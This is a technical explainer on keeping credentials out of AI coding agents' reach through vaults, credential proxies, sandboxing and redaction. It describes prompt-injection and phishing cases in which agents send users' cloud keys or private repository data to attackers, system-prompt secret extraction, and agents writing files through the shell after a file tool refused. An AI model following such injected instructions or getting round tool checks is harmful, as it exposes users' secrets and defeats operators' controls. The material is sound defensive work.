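# Keeping credentials out of an AI agent's process: vaults, credential proxies and redaction of secrets

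## How a credential reaches an agent and how it leaks

An AI agent is a language model that a program, called the harness, runs in a loop. The model generates a request for an action, such as running a command or calling a web service. The harness carries it out and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next action. Many of the actions people want from agents require a credential (or secret), a value such as an API key, password, token or private key that proves the right to use a service. An agent therefore needs to use credentials, but it can repeat anything it can read, either by mistake or because a stranger planted instructions to do so.

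Engineers have two main remedies. The first is to keep the credential outside the agent's reach and have a separate program, called a credential proxy, add it to outgoing requests. The second, used as a backup, is to remove known secret values from the text that comes back before the model reads it. How much either remedy helps depends on where the credential would otherwise have been, which is easiest to find out by following one credential through one job.

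### One run of a coding agent

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to open a GitHub issue (a note attached to a software project) about a failing test. The agent can run shell commands, and the machine has `gh`, GitHub's command-line tool. The model will very likely pick `gh issue create`, which GitHub's manual (2026) gives as an example.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a few facts about the machine and the developer's message, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, in this case `gh issue create` with a title and a body. The harness starts a shell, which starts `gh`. `gh` looks up a token and sends it to GitHub in an encrypted web request. GitHub creates the issue and replies with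 its address, which `gh` prints. The harness captures the printed text, appends it to the prompt as a tool result and queries the model again, and the model returns a final answer with the issue's address.

A model's context is all the text it receives at a step. In Codex the context mostly grows, because the harness resends the whole history with every request. Each prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, which lets the provider reuse earlier computation. One turn can include hundreds of tool calls. If a secret enters the context at the third call, the harness sends it over the network again with the fourth call and every later one, until the harness replaces the history with a shorter version. Even then, a summary could contain the secret.

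When this run goes smoothly, the token never enters the context, because `gh` uses it and prints only an address. According to GitHub's *gh auth login*, the tool saves its token in the operating system's credential store after a browser login, and falls back to a plain-text file if it finds no store or cannot use it. For automation, the same manual page recommends the environment variable `GH_TOKEN`. An environment variable is a named value that a program receives when it starts and by default passes on to every program it starts. GitHub's *gh-auth-token* (2026) also documents a command for printing the token. If a model runs this command while investigating a login error, it puts the token into a tool result.

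The token is a bearer token, which means anyone who copies the string can do whatever the developer can do with it.

Over the run and its aftermath the token can end up in eight places.

| Place | How the token gets there | Who can read it there |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The developer pastes it into the chat, or an operator writes it into the standing instructions | The model, and the provider that runs the model |
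| Configuration file | `gh` falls back to plain text, or the project keeps its keys in a `.env` file | Any command that runs under the developer's account |
| Environment variable | The developer or an automation service sets `GH_TOKEN` | Every process that inherits it, and often others under the same account |
| Process memory | `gh` loads it to build the request | That process, and any program with the right to inspect it |
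| Tool result | A command prints it | The model, and the provider |
| Transcript | The harness saves the session to disk | Any program or backup that reaches the harness's folder |
| Log | A script or an automation job records its output | Anyone with access to the log |
| Long-term memory | The agent writes itself a note for later sessions | Every later session that loads the note |

Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* lists about a dozen configuration files that commonly hold credentials, including `.env`, `~/.git-credentials`, `~/.aws/credentials`, `~/.kube/config` and `.npmrc`, and warns that even read-only access to a code directory can expose them. A blog post, eve.gd's *Claude Code can consume transmit and compromise your env files* (2026), calls it naive to expect a developer's machine to hold only test keys, because smaller custom services often have no test mode and take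 a long time to imitate locally, so live keys end up in local `.env` files. This is one developer's argument rather than a measurement, but it matches how people work.

The harness also has its own credentials, at least for the model provider. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent Claude Code stores API keys and tokens in the macOS Keychain where it can, and on Linux in a file with mode 0600, which only the owner's account can read. A shell command that the agent starts under that account can therefore still read the file, unless something else blocks access.

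Loading a value into memory is different from showing it to the model, though people often confuse the two. The security vendor Knostic made this distinction in *Claude loads secrets without permission*, which complained that Claude Code loaded the contents of `.env` files without asking. Knostic wrote that the values went into the program's runtime memory and not directly into the context, but that a harmless-looking `echo` command could then print them. Claude Code may well behave differently now, but the distinction applies to any harness.

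Developers forget that credentials can end up in session transcripts. According to Anthropic, Claude Code keeps its transcripts on the local disk in unencrypted plain text, for 30 days by default. They include every tool result. The blogger at rentierdigital.xyz lists commands that put a secret there during ordinary work (`gh auth token`, `cat .env`, `printenv`), along with the simplest route, a developer pasting a token into the chat and asking the agent to use it.

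Long-term memory outlasts even the transcript. Claude Code keeps its subagents' memory folder until the user deletes it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a different risk with such stores, which is that an agent reloads an attacker's instruction from a memory file each time it starts. It would also reload a token saved in that file.

### How the token gets out

The model may leak a token by mistake, for example by pasting a command's full output into an issue for completeness when that output contains the token. It may also leak the token because of prompt injection, which is text placed in what an agent reads to make it follow someone else's instructions. The text can sit in a web page, a README file or an existing issue that the agent reads before it writes a new one.

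GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains the security design of GitHub Agentic Workflows, a product that runs agents inside the company's automation service, GitHub Actions. By default, everything in an Actions job shares one zone of trust, and keys sit in environment variables and configuration files that every process on the virtual machine can see. If an agent with shell access follows injected instructions, it can search configuration files, SSH keys, workflow logs and `/proc`, the part of a Linux system that exposes the state of running processes. It can then upload what it found to the web or encode it in a public issue, pull request or comment.

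That last exit matters for the run above because the agent's job is to open an issue. A firewall that lets the agent reach GitHub also lets this leak through.

The usual precaution is a sandbox, a restricted environment that separates the agent's commands from the host machine. Sandboxes vary a good deal in what they cover. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that comes with the harness. Tools that the user connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting outside tools to agents, run outside the sandbox and have to enforce their own limits. A sandbox also protects only the host from the agent, so it does not protect a token such as `GH_TOKEN` that is stored inside it.

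### Three aims that are easy to confuse

When someone claims that "the agent never has the key", they could mean any of three things:

- The model never sees the secret: the value appears nowhere in its context.
- The agent's process and its child processes never hold the secret.
- The agent cannot misuse the access that the secret gives.

A system can meet one of these and miss another, and the GitHub run is enough to show it.

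In the smooth run, the model sees only the address of the new issue. But `GH_TOKEN` is in the shell's environment, so it is also in the environment of the test suite that the agent runs and of any install script that comes with a package the tests need. Any of these can send the value to a stranger without the model's help. The model can also send the value without seeing it, by writing a command that contains `$GH_TOKEN`, which the shell replaces with the real value when it runs the command. The model's request in the transcript would contain the variable's name but not its value.

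GitHub Agentic Workflows keeps the token out of the agent's environment altogether. The agent runs in its own container. A gateway in a separate container holds the credentials for GitHub and other tools, and a proxy holds the key for the model provider, so neither the model nor any process it starts has a secret to leak. The agent can still misuse its access. GitHub gives the example of an agent that overwhelms a project's maintainers with pointless issues and pull requests, or puts objectionable links in them. The product therefore also holds the agent's writes and checks them before they take effect.

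On July 6, 2026, Noma Security disclosed GitLost, an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows. According to Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection*, a vendor's guide, the proof of concept used a public issue to steer a workflow that could read private repositories and post public comments. By this account, nobody needed to steal a key, because the agent used the access its owner had given it. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) mentions a similar incident from 2025, in which a poisoned issue led an assistant connected to GitHub through MCP to publish a developer's private repository data.

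A leaked credential can also do little harm if its permissions are narrow. For example, a user might paste into the chat a token that can only create issues in one scratch repository and that expires within an hour. The token would then be in the model's context, the agent's processes and the transcript, but a thief could do very little with it. Few tokens are that narrow in practice. GitHub requires a classic personal access token passed to the login command to have at least the `repo`, `read:org` and `gist` permissions, which is a lot of authority for filing one bug report.

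Keeping a secret out of the agent's processes also keeps it from the model, provided that no service sends it back in a response, because the harness cannot put a value it never holds into the context. A secret kept only out of the context can still be present in the processes. A builder who can implement only one kind of separation should therefore start with the processes, and treat limiting misuse as a separate task.

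### What leaks in practice: the agent-skills study

The best measurement so far of how credentials leak concerns agent skills. A skill is a folder that contains an instruction file in ordinary language, usually called `SKILL.md`, and often scripts for the agent to run. In *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the format to Anthropic in October 2025 and count several dozen products that have since adopted it. The same skill runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's API but with the user's full local privileges in Claude Code, unless the user turns on its isolation modes. The large community marketplaces require no security review.

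Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, drew a random 10% sample (17,022) of the 170,226 skills on one such marketplace, SkillsMP, as of February 12, 2026. They used a keyword search for signs of credentials to discard about half. They then analyzed the remaining instructions and code more closely for credentials that flow into network calls, log statements or files, which left 3,156 candidates.

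They then ran every candidate. Each skill got its own container with a default installation of Claude Code and a set of mock credentials, supplied through environment variables, configuration files and the skill's own documented parameters. Each mock credential carried a marker unique to the skill, so that any leak could be traced. The researchers ran each skill three times on an ordinary task and three times with a hostile instruction planted in the material the skill would read, and monitored network traffic, file writes and printed output. A skill moved on to manual review if it showed signs of a leak in two of the three ordinary runs or in any hostile run. Three of the authors reviewed the 1,427 skills that met this threshold and judged 907 harmless, mostly because sending the credential was the skill's declared purpose.

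That left 520 affected skills, 3.1% of the sample, with 1,708 separate issues between them. Carelessness explained 437 of the skills and malice 83. The careless skills accounted for 1,371 of the issues, and 1,007 of those, or 73.5%, were of one kind: the code printed the secret or wrote it to a debug log. (Readers of the abstract may take the percentage to cover all 1,708 issues. On that base it would be 59%.)

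Debug printing is mostly harmless on a developer's own terminal, but in an agent loop the harness captures whatever a program prints to standard output and adds it to the context. One skill for Google Workspace printed both its access token and its refresh token, the longer-lived credential used to get new access tokens. Chen and colleagues point out that a request as plain as "show me the tokens in the output" then retrieves them, and they confirmed the leak in the sandbox with planted text. They advise harness builders to remove recognisable credentials from the output before the model receives it.

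Most of the remaining careless issues were secrets written directly into the skill's source (249 issues, 107 skills) or passed as command-line arguments or similar parameters (110 issues, 77 skills), where other processes on the machine can read them. Only 5 issues involved leftovers such as shell history and temporary files. A conventional code scanner would have missed much of this, because in 76.3% of the affected skills the exposure appeared only when the researchers read the instructions and the code together.

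The 3.1% figure is probably an underestimate for SkillsMP. The study ran only skills that the keyword search had flagged, and it limited each run to 120 seconds. The code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript, and it lost track of a secret once the code copied it into another variable. The rate may differ on other marketplaces. The percentage also counts every skill equally, regardless of how many people use it. The mock credentials prove that a value reached an exposed channel, but not that anyone later collected it.

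One headline figure is less reliable. Chen and colleagues report that 466 of the 520 skills (89.6%) leak "during normal execution", but by their own classification, 237 of the careless skills leaked in at most one of the three ordinary runs and leaked under planted instructions. The two statements are consistent only if "normal execution" includes normal work on hostile material. That definition is fair for an agent that reads the open web, but most readers won't understand the phrase that way.

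The 83 malicious skills show that credentials can leak through a process without involving the model, because a script can read SSH keys from the disk and post them to an attacker. Li and colleagues describe a campaign that ran through July 2026 and collected SSH keys, cloud credentials and package-manager tokens from developers' workstations and build machines. It passed 1.7 million installations before anyone disrupted it, and redacting secrets from what the model reads would not have slowed it down.

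### When the user delivers the attack

Hostile instructions can reach an agent through its own user, although most discussion of prompt injection assumes they arrive from outside, in a web page or a file. Anthropic tested this route in an internal exercise in February 2026. A researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it in Claude Code. The prompt read like routine setup work, but it included steps telling Claude to read `~/.aws/credentials`, the file where Amazon's cloud tools keep their keys, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. The team then repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials out in 24 of those runs.

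Anthropic's figures for ordinary prompt injection are lower. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, and 5 to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. The tests are too different to compare directly, and 25 repeats of one prompt measure how reliable that prompt is, not how often phishing works. Still, the gap is what one would expect, because the defences look for instructions that conflict with what the user wants. In the phishing test the user had typed the instructions, so a classifier had no such conflict to detect. Anthropic's engineers remark that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing.

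A confirmation dialog also gives little protection. In Anthropic's usage data, people approved roughly 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and someone who has just pasted in a colleague's instructions has good reason to approve the next prompt.

The engineers therefore concluded that only limits on the environment would have stopped the attack. Network controls would have blocked the upload whatever its purpose, and file-system boundaries would have kept `~/.aws` out of the agent's reach. Neither depends on a person or a model recognising the attack.

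Preventing the agent from opening the file is the better of the two limits, because it keeps the keys in that file out of the agent's context and transcript as well as out of anything it sends. A network rule would have stopped this upload because it went to an unfamiliar address, but it would not have stopped the agent from putting the same keys in a GitHub issue if GitHub was a permitted site. By then, the keys could also have been in the context and the transcript.

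After the exercise, the team shared the working prompt in Slack, the company's chat system. Someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack, so the team added a marker string to the thread to detect if an agent picked the prompt up.

### Why telling the model to keep a secret enforces nothing

When a token is in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the conversation), the easiest defence is to tell the model there never to reveal it. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues tested this defence on 363 models from OpenRouter, a service that offers many providers' models through one interface. They gave each model a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and a strict order not to disclose it in any form. An AI agent guided by a researcher then tried to talk each model into revealing the code, and succeeded with 296 of them, about 82%.

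Of the other 67, the researchers had discarded 17, and 50 were still pending when they wrote up the results, so these are not evidence of resistance. Every model on which the campaign reached a result revealed its code.

A success here means only that a model followed a user's request over its standing instructions at least once, against an attacker who could adapt and try again. The result also doesn't carry over directly to real keys, because the code was a meaningless string and nothing in the prompt presented it as a password. A model might or might not be less likely to reveal something that looks like an API key. These caveats matter less to a builder than to someone comparing models, because an attacker needs to get the token only once.

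A model receives the system prompt, the user's messages and the tool results as one stream of text. The harness labels each part, but the labels are only conventions. Developers train models to give the system prompt priority, which helps but doesn't guarantee that they will. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, therefore tells developers to keep API keys and database passwords out of system prompts.

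The instruction "Do not read the `.env` file" fails for the same reason. It also affects only the model, so it can't stop a malicious install script from reading `GH_TOKEN` from its environment.

The harness applies its permission rules regardless of what the model writes. Claude Code has such rules, but Anthropic cautions that a rule about shell commands does not match every form a command can take. For example, a rule against `cat .env` may not stop a Python script from opening the same file, whereas leaving the file out of the sandbox prevents both the command and the script from reading it.

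## Store credentials where the agent's process cannot open them

Credentials kept out of the agent's sandbox are usually stored in a vault, which encrypts them and controls who may retrieve or use them. For an agent, the access control matters more than the encryption, because encryption protects credentials on a stolen disk but not from an agent that can run a command to get the plaintext out of the vault.

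### Encryption at rest

Suppose a vault has to store the GitHub token from the earlier run. The standard method is envelope encryption, which uses two keys. Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* gives the steps, which for a vault look like this:

1. The vault generates a random data key on its own machine.
2. It encrypts the token with the data key.
3. A key-management service (KMS) encrypts the data key with a second key, the key-encryption key, which never leaves the service.
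4. The vault saves the encrypted token and the encrypted data key side by side, and discards the plain data key.

To use the token later, the vault sends the encrypted data key to the KMS, gets the decrypted key back and uses it to decrypt the token. Google recommends generating a new data key for every write and never using the same key for two users' data.

The second key needs protection as well. A builder could encrypt it under a third, but as AWS, Amazon's cloud business, puts it, "eventually, one key must remain in plaintext". AWS keeps its own top-level keys inside special hardware, and customers have to call the service to use them. On a laptop, the equivalent is often a password the user types, or a keychain the operating system unlocks at login.

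Someone who steals the disk or copies the database gets an encrypted token and an encrypted data key, which are useless without the second key. This protection disappears if the second key is on the same disk or in the same backup. It also doesn't stop an attacker who controls a process allowed to request decryption, because the KMS will decrypt the data key for that process.

How bad that is depends on where the second key is. *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents* (Posta, 2026) explains this for agentgateway, a proxy whose commercial edition stores users' tokens. It compares three designs by how much of the store an attacker can read after taking over the process that manages it.

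In the simplest design, the process loads the second key from its server cluster's configuration. An attacker who copies that key once can then use another machine to decrypt every token without leaving a record. Posta says nobody should use this design in production, although his example configuration marks it as the default.

In the next design, the second key is in a KMS and the process has standing permission to request decryption. The attacker has to stay connected and make a call for each token, and the owner can see the calls in a log and withdraw the permission. Posta says an attacker could still loop through the whole table, possibly faster than anyone responds, so his claim that this design prevents decryption "silently, in bulk, and offline" is too strong on "in bulk".

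The strictest design removes the standing permission. For each request, a separate service checks the user's login and then gives the process a short-lived permission to decrypt that user's token. When the vault encrypted each data key, it tied the key to a keyed hash of its owner's identity, so the KMS won't let a permission for Alice's token decrypt Bob's. An intruder could still see the tokens that the process decrypts for live requests, but couldn't decrypt the rest. This design adds delay, code and another service to protect, which seems excessive for one developer with five tokens but reasonable for a company that stores a token for every employee.

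Some products don't encrypt credentials until the operator turns encryption on. Permit.io, an authorization vendor, sells a gateway that stores credentials and adds them to agents' requests. According to its *Security* page, encryption at rest is off by default, and without the key-management option the gateway logs a warning but still writes credentials to its store in plaintext. The gateway never returns a stored secret through any interface, even to an administrator, according to the company's *Credentials & Connections* guide. An agent therefore can't retrieve a key by asking the gateway, but anyone who copies an unencrypted store can read every key in it. A buyer has to check separately whether a product encrypts its store and whether its interfaces return secrets.

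### Who gets the plaintext

Some vaults return a secret to the agent on request. TechStackups, a site for developers, describes connecting Claude Code to the password manager Bitwarden through MCP. The agent fetched a password, opened a web app's login page and filled in the form. This is better than keeping the password in a text file, but the agent still received the raw password in a tool result, with all the risks that brings.

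The password manager company 1Password says it won't expose raw credentials through MCP. It argues that secrets should stay safe even if the systems around them are compromised, and that credentials should travel over a channel that behaves predictably, which an agent doesn't. 1Password sells products in this area, but its argument doesn't depend on them.

OpenClaw, an agent system, offers both kinds of access in one store. According to OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy*, nobody can read a "protected secret" back after saving it, and the system uses it only in certain configuration fields or through its proxy. An "agent-readable" value, which suits settings that aren't secret, goes in plaintext into the environment of the agent's commands, and the documentation warns that the agent can print, send or save it. Users can also add a secret without pasting it into the chat. The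 agent names the entry it needs, the user types the value into a masked prompt, and OpenClaw writes it directly to the store.

Many developers settle for something in between, a script that fetches the secret just before a command needs it:

`GH_TOKEN=$(get-secret github) gh issue create`

Here `get-secret` stands for any vault's command-line client. With this script, the project contains no key, the copy on disk is encrypted, and the vault can log each fetch. But the script still puts the plaintext in an environment variable, in a shell that the agent controls. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) calls environment variables "an injection mechanism, not a place of safety".

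The agent can also run `get-secret github` by itself and read the output. If the client is already logged in, the agent can probably run `get-secret stripe` too. Replacing a `.env` file that holds one key with the script can therefore increase what an attacker gets, because a logged-in vault client exposes everything its login covers.

The alternative is a vault that releases secrets only to a credential proxy or a broker (a program that performs the whole authenticated action for the agent). *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026), an individual proposal submitted to the internet standards body IETF, requires that the agent's environment have no network connection to the vault, no permission to read secrets and no access to the files that hold them.

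This makes the program that can reach the vault the best target in the system. Hartman gives the example of LiteLLM, a gateway that holds keys for many model providers. In March 2026 attackers put a credential stealer into its published packages. The stealer collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, model-provider keys and `.env` files from machines that ran the packages. Hartman cites an estimate that the whole campaign affected about 500,000 corporate identities. The proxy or broker should therefore have a small codebase, few dependencies and a machine or container where nothing else runs.

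### What the operating system has to separate

No process that the agent can start should be able to reach the vault. Checks inside the harness don't achieve this. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, which found that access checks sit in individual tools. When the file tool refused to write a file, the agent could write it through the shell.

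The operating system's checks apply to every program, but by default they depend mostly on the user account the program runs under. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) points out that a process outside a sandbox can read any file its user can. That includes a vault's files if the agent runs under the account that owns them.

Memory is only slightly better protected. On Linux, a process can usually use `/proc` to read the environment variables that other processes under the same account started with. Reading their memory requires the debugging interface, which some distributions let a process use only on its own children.

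A desktop keychain encrypts its contents and may also check which program is requesting a secret. These protections don't help much if the agent can run the approved program. For example, `gh auth token` prints the GitHub token even when `gh` keeps it in the keychain.

The vault's socket needs the same protection as its files. A Unix socket is a connection point for processes on one machine, and it looks like a file. If a vault answers every request that arrives on its socket, any process that can connect to the socket can get the secrets.

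Environment files are harder to hide because the project itself may need them. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes a tradeoff. If the agent can read the project's `.env`, the tests keep running, but injected text can make the agent read the keys. If the harness blocks access, some ordinary work stops. Where the service offers test-only keys, using them in that file would avoid the dilemma. The paper more firmly recommends hiding fixed login locations, such as SSH keys and cloud logins, from every tool in every mode, but it reports that its own harness doesn't yet do this.

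Claude Code's sandbox can hide chosen credential files and variables from shell commands. According to the handbook, this setting doesn't cover the built-in file tools. It also doesn't cover hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) or local MCP servers, both of which run outside the sandbox with the user's full access.

A list of forbidden files also fails when someone installs a new tool that keeps its token in a file not on the list. *Aegis OS* (2026), a design for running coding agents, avoids this on Linux by covering every home directory with an empty one. It then puts back only the compilers, the agent's workspace and a few other folders. For Rust, it restores the folder of programs but leaves out `credentials.toml`, which holds the token for publishing packages.

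A builder can choose among four degrees of separation between the agent and the program that holds the secrets.

| Arrangement | What the agent can still reach | What an attacker needs to get further |
|---|---|---|
| Same user | The vault's files, client and login session | An ordinary command |
| Separate user | Files open to all accounts, and sockets that admit the agent's account | A permission mistake or a flaw in the operating system's kernel |
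| Container | Whatever the operator mounts or passes in | A careless mount or a flaw in the kernel, which the container shares with the host |
| Virtual machine | Shared folders and any service on its network | A careless share or a flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine |

Running the proxy under the same user account as the agent is the easiest arrangement to install. In the secrets tool fnox, the command `fnox proxy run -- claude` starts Claude Code with placeholder values and a local proxy that replaces them with the real secrets in outgoing requests. According to fnox's *Credential proxy*, this "is not a sandbox". A process under the same account can ignore the proxy settings, read fnox's configuration or run `fnox get`. For untrusted agents, the documentation recommends a container or virtual machine that has no access to the credential stores and can reach the network only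 through the proxy.

On its own, fnox's proxy protects against accidental leaks. If the agent runs `printenv` while debugging, the transcript will contain a placeholder, but an attacker who tricks the agent into running `fnox get` will still get the token.

A separate account is a big improvement for little effort, provided the agent's account can't use `sudo` to act as another user. A container hides more by default, but operators can undo this with one option. Anthropic's deployment guide gives an example of a container that runs as an unprivileged user, has no network, and can communicate with the outside only through the proxy's Unix socket. Mounting the vault's socket instead would give the agent the secrets. Mounting Docker's control socket would be worse, because the agent could then start a new container with access to the host's files.

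A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel doesn't directly expose the host. Anthropic says that Firecracker, a lightweight system for running virtual machines, can boot one in under 125 milliseconds.

Cloud machines often have a metadata address, an internal web address from which a process can fetch the machine's own cloud credentials. Unless that address is blocked, an agent with an empty home directory and a clean environment could still get credentials there.

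In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested their own company's product, Corvic Security Vault, by running code inside its sandbox to look for secrets. None of the 20 environment variables resembled a credential, none of 12 common credential files existed, and requests to the AWS and Google Cloud metadata addresses timed out. All 16 probes, including some that tested outgoing requests, had the expected result.

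This is a small test by the vendor, and a search for known token formats can miss unfamiliar ones. The test also covers only what code in the sandbox could see. Kenney and colleagues did not verify the vault's encryption or key management.

### How the agent proves its identity

The vault or proxy has to verify which agent is calling. If the agent proves this with a permanent password, the builder has replaced one long-lived secret with another. Three common methods avoid this.

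On a single machine, a vault can use the operating system to identify callers. When a process connects to the vault's Unix socket, the kernel can report the process's user account and process number to the vault, so the agent doesn't need a password or token that could be stolen. But if the agent runs under the developer's account, the vault can't use the account to tell the agent's requests from the developer's. Checking the program's name doesn't help if the agent can start the same program.

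A platform that spans many machines can issue a running program a workload identity, which is a short-lived certificate or token. Hartman's design uses SPIRE, an open-source system that checks the machine and the process, then issues an identity that lasts an hour by default. The agent has to pass the checks again to get another.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft whose authors include employees of AWS, OpenAI and Okta, calls static API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity. The agent program holds the credentials, but the draft requires that the language model have no access to them. This separation works for a program with a few fixed tools. If the model can run shell commands as the same user as the program, it can probably use whatever the program can use, so the builder also has to prevent shell commands from using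 the agent's identity.

The third option is a token that lasts for one session or even one command. OpenClaw creates a random password for each command that uses its proxy and revokes it when the command ends. Both the command and the agent can read this password, but a copy is useless on another machine because the proxy accepts connections only from the same machine. Until OpenClaw revokes it, the password gives access to the proxy under that command's rules but doesn't reveal the stored secrets.

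All three methods identify a process. An agent that follows injected instructions is still the same process, so it will pass every identity check.

### What a short lifetime buys

A vault can also make stolen credentials less useful by issuing ones that expire quickly. If the theft happens at a random moment in the credential's life, the thief can use a one-hour token for 30 minutes on average, compared with 45 days for a 90-day key. A busy agent gets a new token every hour, so there is still nearly always one to steal.

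Short credential lifetimes help most when someone finds a copy later. Suppose a newly issued one-hour token gets into a Claude Code transcript that stays on disk for 30 days, or 720 hours, and a thief reads it at a random moment in that period. The chance that the token still works is 1 in 720, whereas a newly issued 90-day key would work at any point in the 30 days.

A token's expiry does little to limit a thief who uses the token immediately. If injected text makes the agent send its token to a waiting script, the script can copy private repositories within minutes and, if the token's permissions allow it, create a new key that outlasts the token. The injected agent can also request another token when the first expires.

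Hartman's proposal tries to close this gap by tying each token to a private key. The agent signs every request with the key, so the token alone is useless. But the agent's process holds both, and Hartman concedes that an attacker who takes both defeats the protection. The service also has to check the signature, and Posta notes that services don't do this for GitHub's personal access tokens, ordinary API keys or most tokens for commercial web services.

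The two disagree about which design should come first. Hartman prefers to give the agent a short-lived token and use a proxy only where a service can't support that, because a proxy slows every call, blocks them all if it fails, and has to understand each service's requests. Posta, whose company sells a proxy, would use the proxy first and keep even temporary tokens away from the agent. Posta has the better argument for agents that read untrusted text, since an attacker who injects instructions can use a token within seconds. Hartman's objections about overhead and reliability matter, but engineers know how to handle those problems.

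The two designs also work well together, because the proxy can hold short-lived tokens itself. For Amazon's services, Permit.io's gateway obtains temporary credentials that last between 15 minutes and 12 hours and signs the agent's requests with them, instead of storing a permanent access key. Any AWS credentials stolen from the gateway would therefore expire within half a day.

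## Have a proxy attach the credential to web requests

A credential proxy adds the secret to a web request after it leaves the agent's sandbox, so programs in the sandbox send requests with a placeholder or no credential. Anthropic recommends this arrangement in its deployment guide, and several vendors have built it into their products.

### One request, step by step

Suppose the coding agent from the earlier example runs in a sandbox and again has to open a GitHub issue. The developer's token is in a vault on the host machine. Inside the sandbox, the variable `GH_TOKEN` is set to `placeholder-7f3a`, and `HTTPS_PROXY` is set to the address of a credential proxy on the host.

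HTTPS encrypts requests with TLS. Before a client sends anything private, the server presents a certificate, which is a signed statement that the server represents a certain web address. The client accepts the certificate only if it was signed by a certificate authority (CA) on the client's list. This check normally stops anyone between the client and the server from reading or changing the request. The proxy has to change the request to attach the credential, so the operator has to add the proxy's own CA to the list in the sandbox.

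The request then goes through seven steps:

1. The model requests `gh issue create`, and the harness runs the command in the sandbox. `gh` reads `GH_TOKEN` and builds a request with the placeholder in its `Authorization` header. Only the vault holds the real token.
2. `gh` connects to the proxy and sends a `CONNECT` message, which requests a tunnel to `api.github.com`. An ordinary proxy would now pass encrypted bytes in both directions without being able to read them. The real token is still only in the vault.
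3. The credential proxy answers in GitHub's place. It generates a certificate for `api.github.com` and signs it with its own CA. `gh` accepts the certificate and sends the request, and the proxy decrypts it. This is TLS termination. The proxy can now read the whole request, but the request contains only the placeholder.
4. The proxy looks up its rules and finds that the placeholder stands for the GitHub token, and that this token may go to `api.github.com`. Without a matching rule, a well-designed proxy refuses the request here, before it fetches the token.
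5. The proxy gets the token from the vault and writes it over the placeholder. The token is now in the proxy's memory as well as in the vault.
6. The proxy opens a second TLS connection, this time to GitHub, checks GitHub's real certificate and sends the altered request. The proxy and GitHub can both read the token. The sandbox can't, and neither can the machines that carry the traffic.
7. GitHub creates the issue and replies with its address. The proxy decrypts the reply, encrypts it again for `gh` and passes it on. `gh` prints the address, and the harness adds it to the context. The token enters the sandbox only if GitHub's reply repeats it.

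Lens' *Credential Bindings* describes nearly the same steps for its own platform, and says that the agent never sees the raw secret in its environment, memory or tool output. The steps above don't guarantee this for tool output, because some services repeat a request's headers in error messages. Unless something filters the reply, the real token then enters the sandbox and the agent's context.

TLS termination also lets the proxy read everything else in the traffic, such as source code and customer records. Kenney and colleagues advise operators to strip authorization headers, cookies and secrets in URLs from the proxy's logs, because a proxy that records full requests would otherwise write every credential to disk.

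### The proxy's certificate authority

Anyone who has the CA's private key can impersonate any website to a program that accepts the CA. The key therefore has to stay outside the sandbox, and only the sandbox should accept the CA, so that a stolen key doesn't endanger the developer's browser. OpenClaw generates a new CA each time its main program, the Gateway, starts. It deletes the CA at shutdown and never adds it to the system's list of accepted CAs. OpenShell, NVIDIA's system for running agents in sandboxes, creates a separate temporary CA for each sandbox, according to the company's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*.

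Getting programs to accept the CA is fiddly because they don't share one list of trusted CAs. OpenShell sets six environment variables to cover Node.js, Deno, curl, Git, the Python library Requests and programs that use the common `SSL_CERT_FILE` setting. A program that uses another list will reject the proxy's certificate, and the command will fail. Certificate checks can also become stricter. Python 3.13 and later expect certain identifiers in a certificate, so OpenClaw includes them in the certificates it generates.

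The proxy also takes over checking the website's identity. In the trace, `gh` never receives GitHub's certificate, so if the proxy accepted a false one, it would send the real token to an impostor. Someone has to keep the proxy's list of CAs up to date. OpenClaw removed one public CA certificate, emSign ECC G3, after an incident at its issuer, eMudhra, and warns that legitimate sites that rely only on that certificate will stop working through the proxy.

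### Change the address the client calls

The simplest setup avoids TLS termination, so nobody has to install a CA. Many programs have a setting for the base URL, the first part of the address they send requests to. In Claude Code it is the variable `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`. If the operator sets it to `http://localhost:8080`, Claude Code sends its model requests unencrypted to a proxy at that address. The proxy adds the API key and forwards the requests to Anthropic over an encrypted connection.

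This works for one service at a time, and only if the program has such a setting. `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` affects only requests to the model, not those to GitHub. Replies can also make a program bypass the proxy. For example, GitHub's API splits long lists into pages and gives the full address of the next page at `api.github.com`. A client that follows this link contacts GitHub directly, without the GitHub token, and usually gets an error.

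A program that ignores the base URL bypasses the proxy. It doesn't get the key, so no credential leaks, but the proxy doesn't log or limit its requests.

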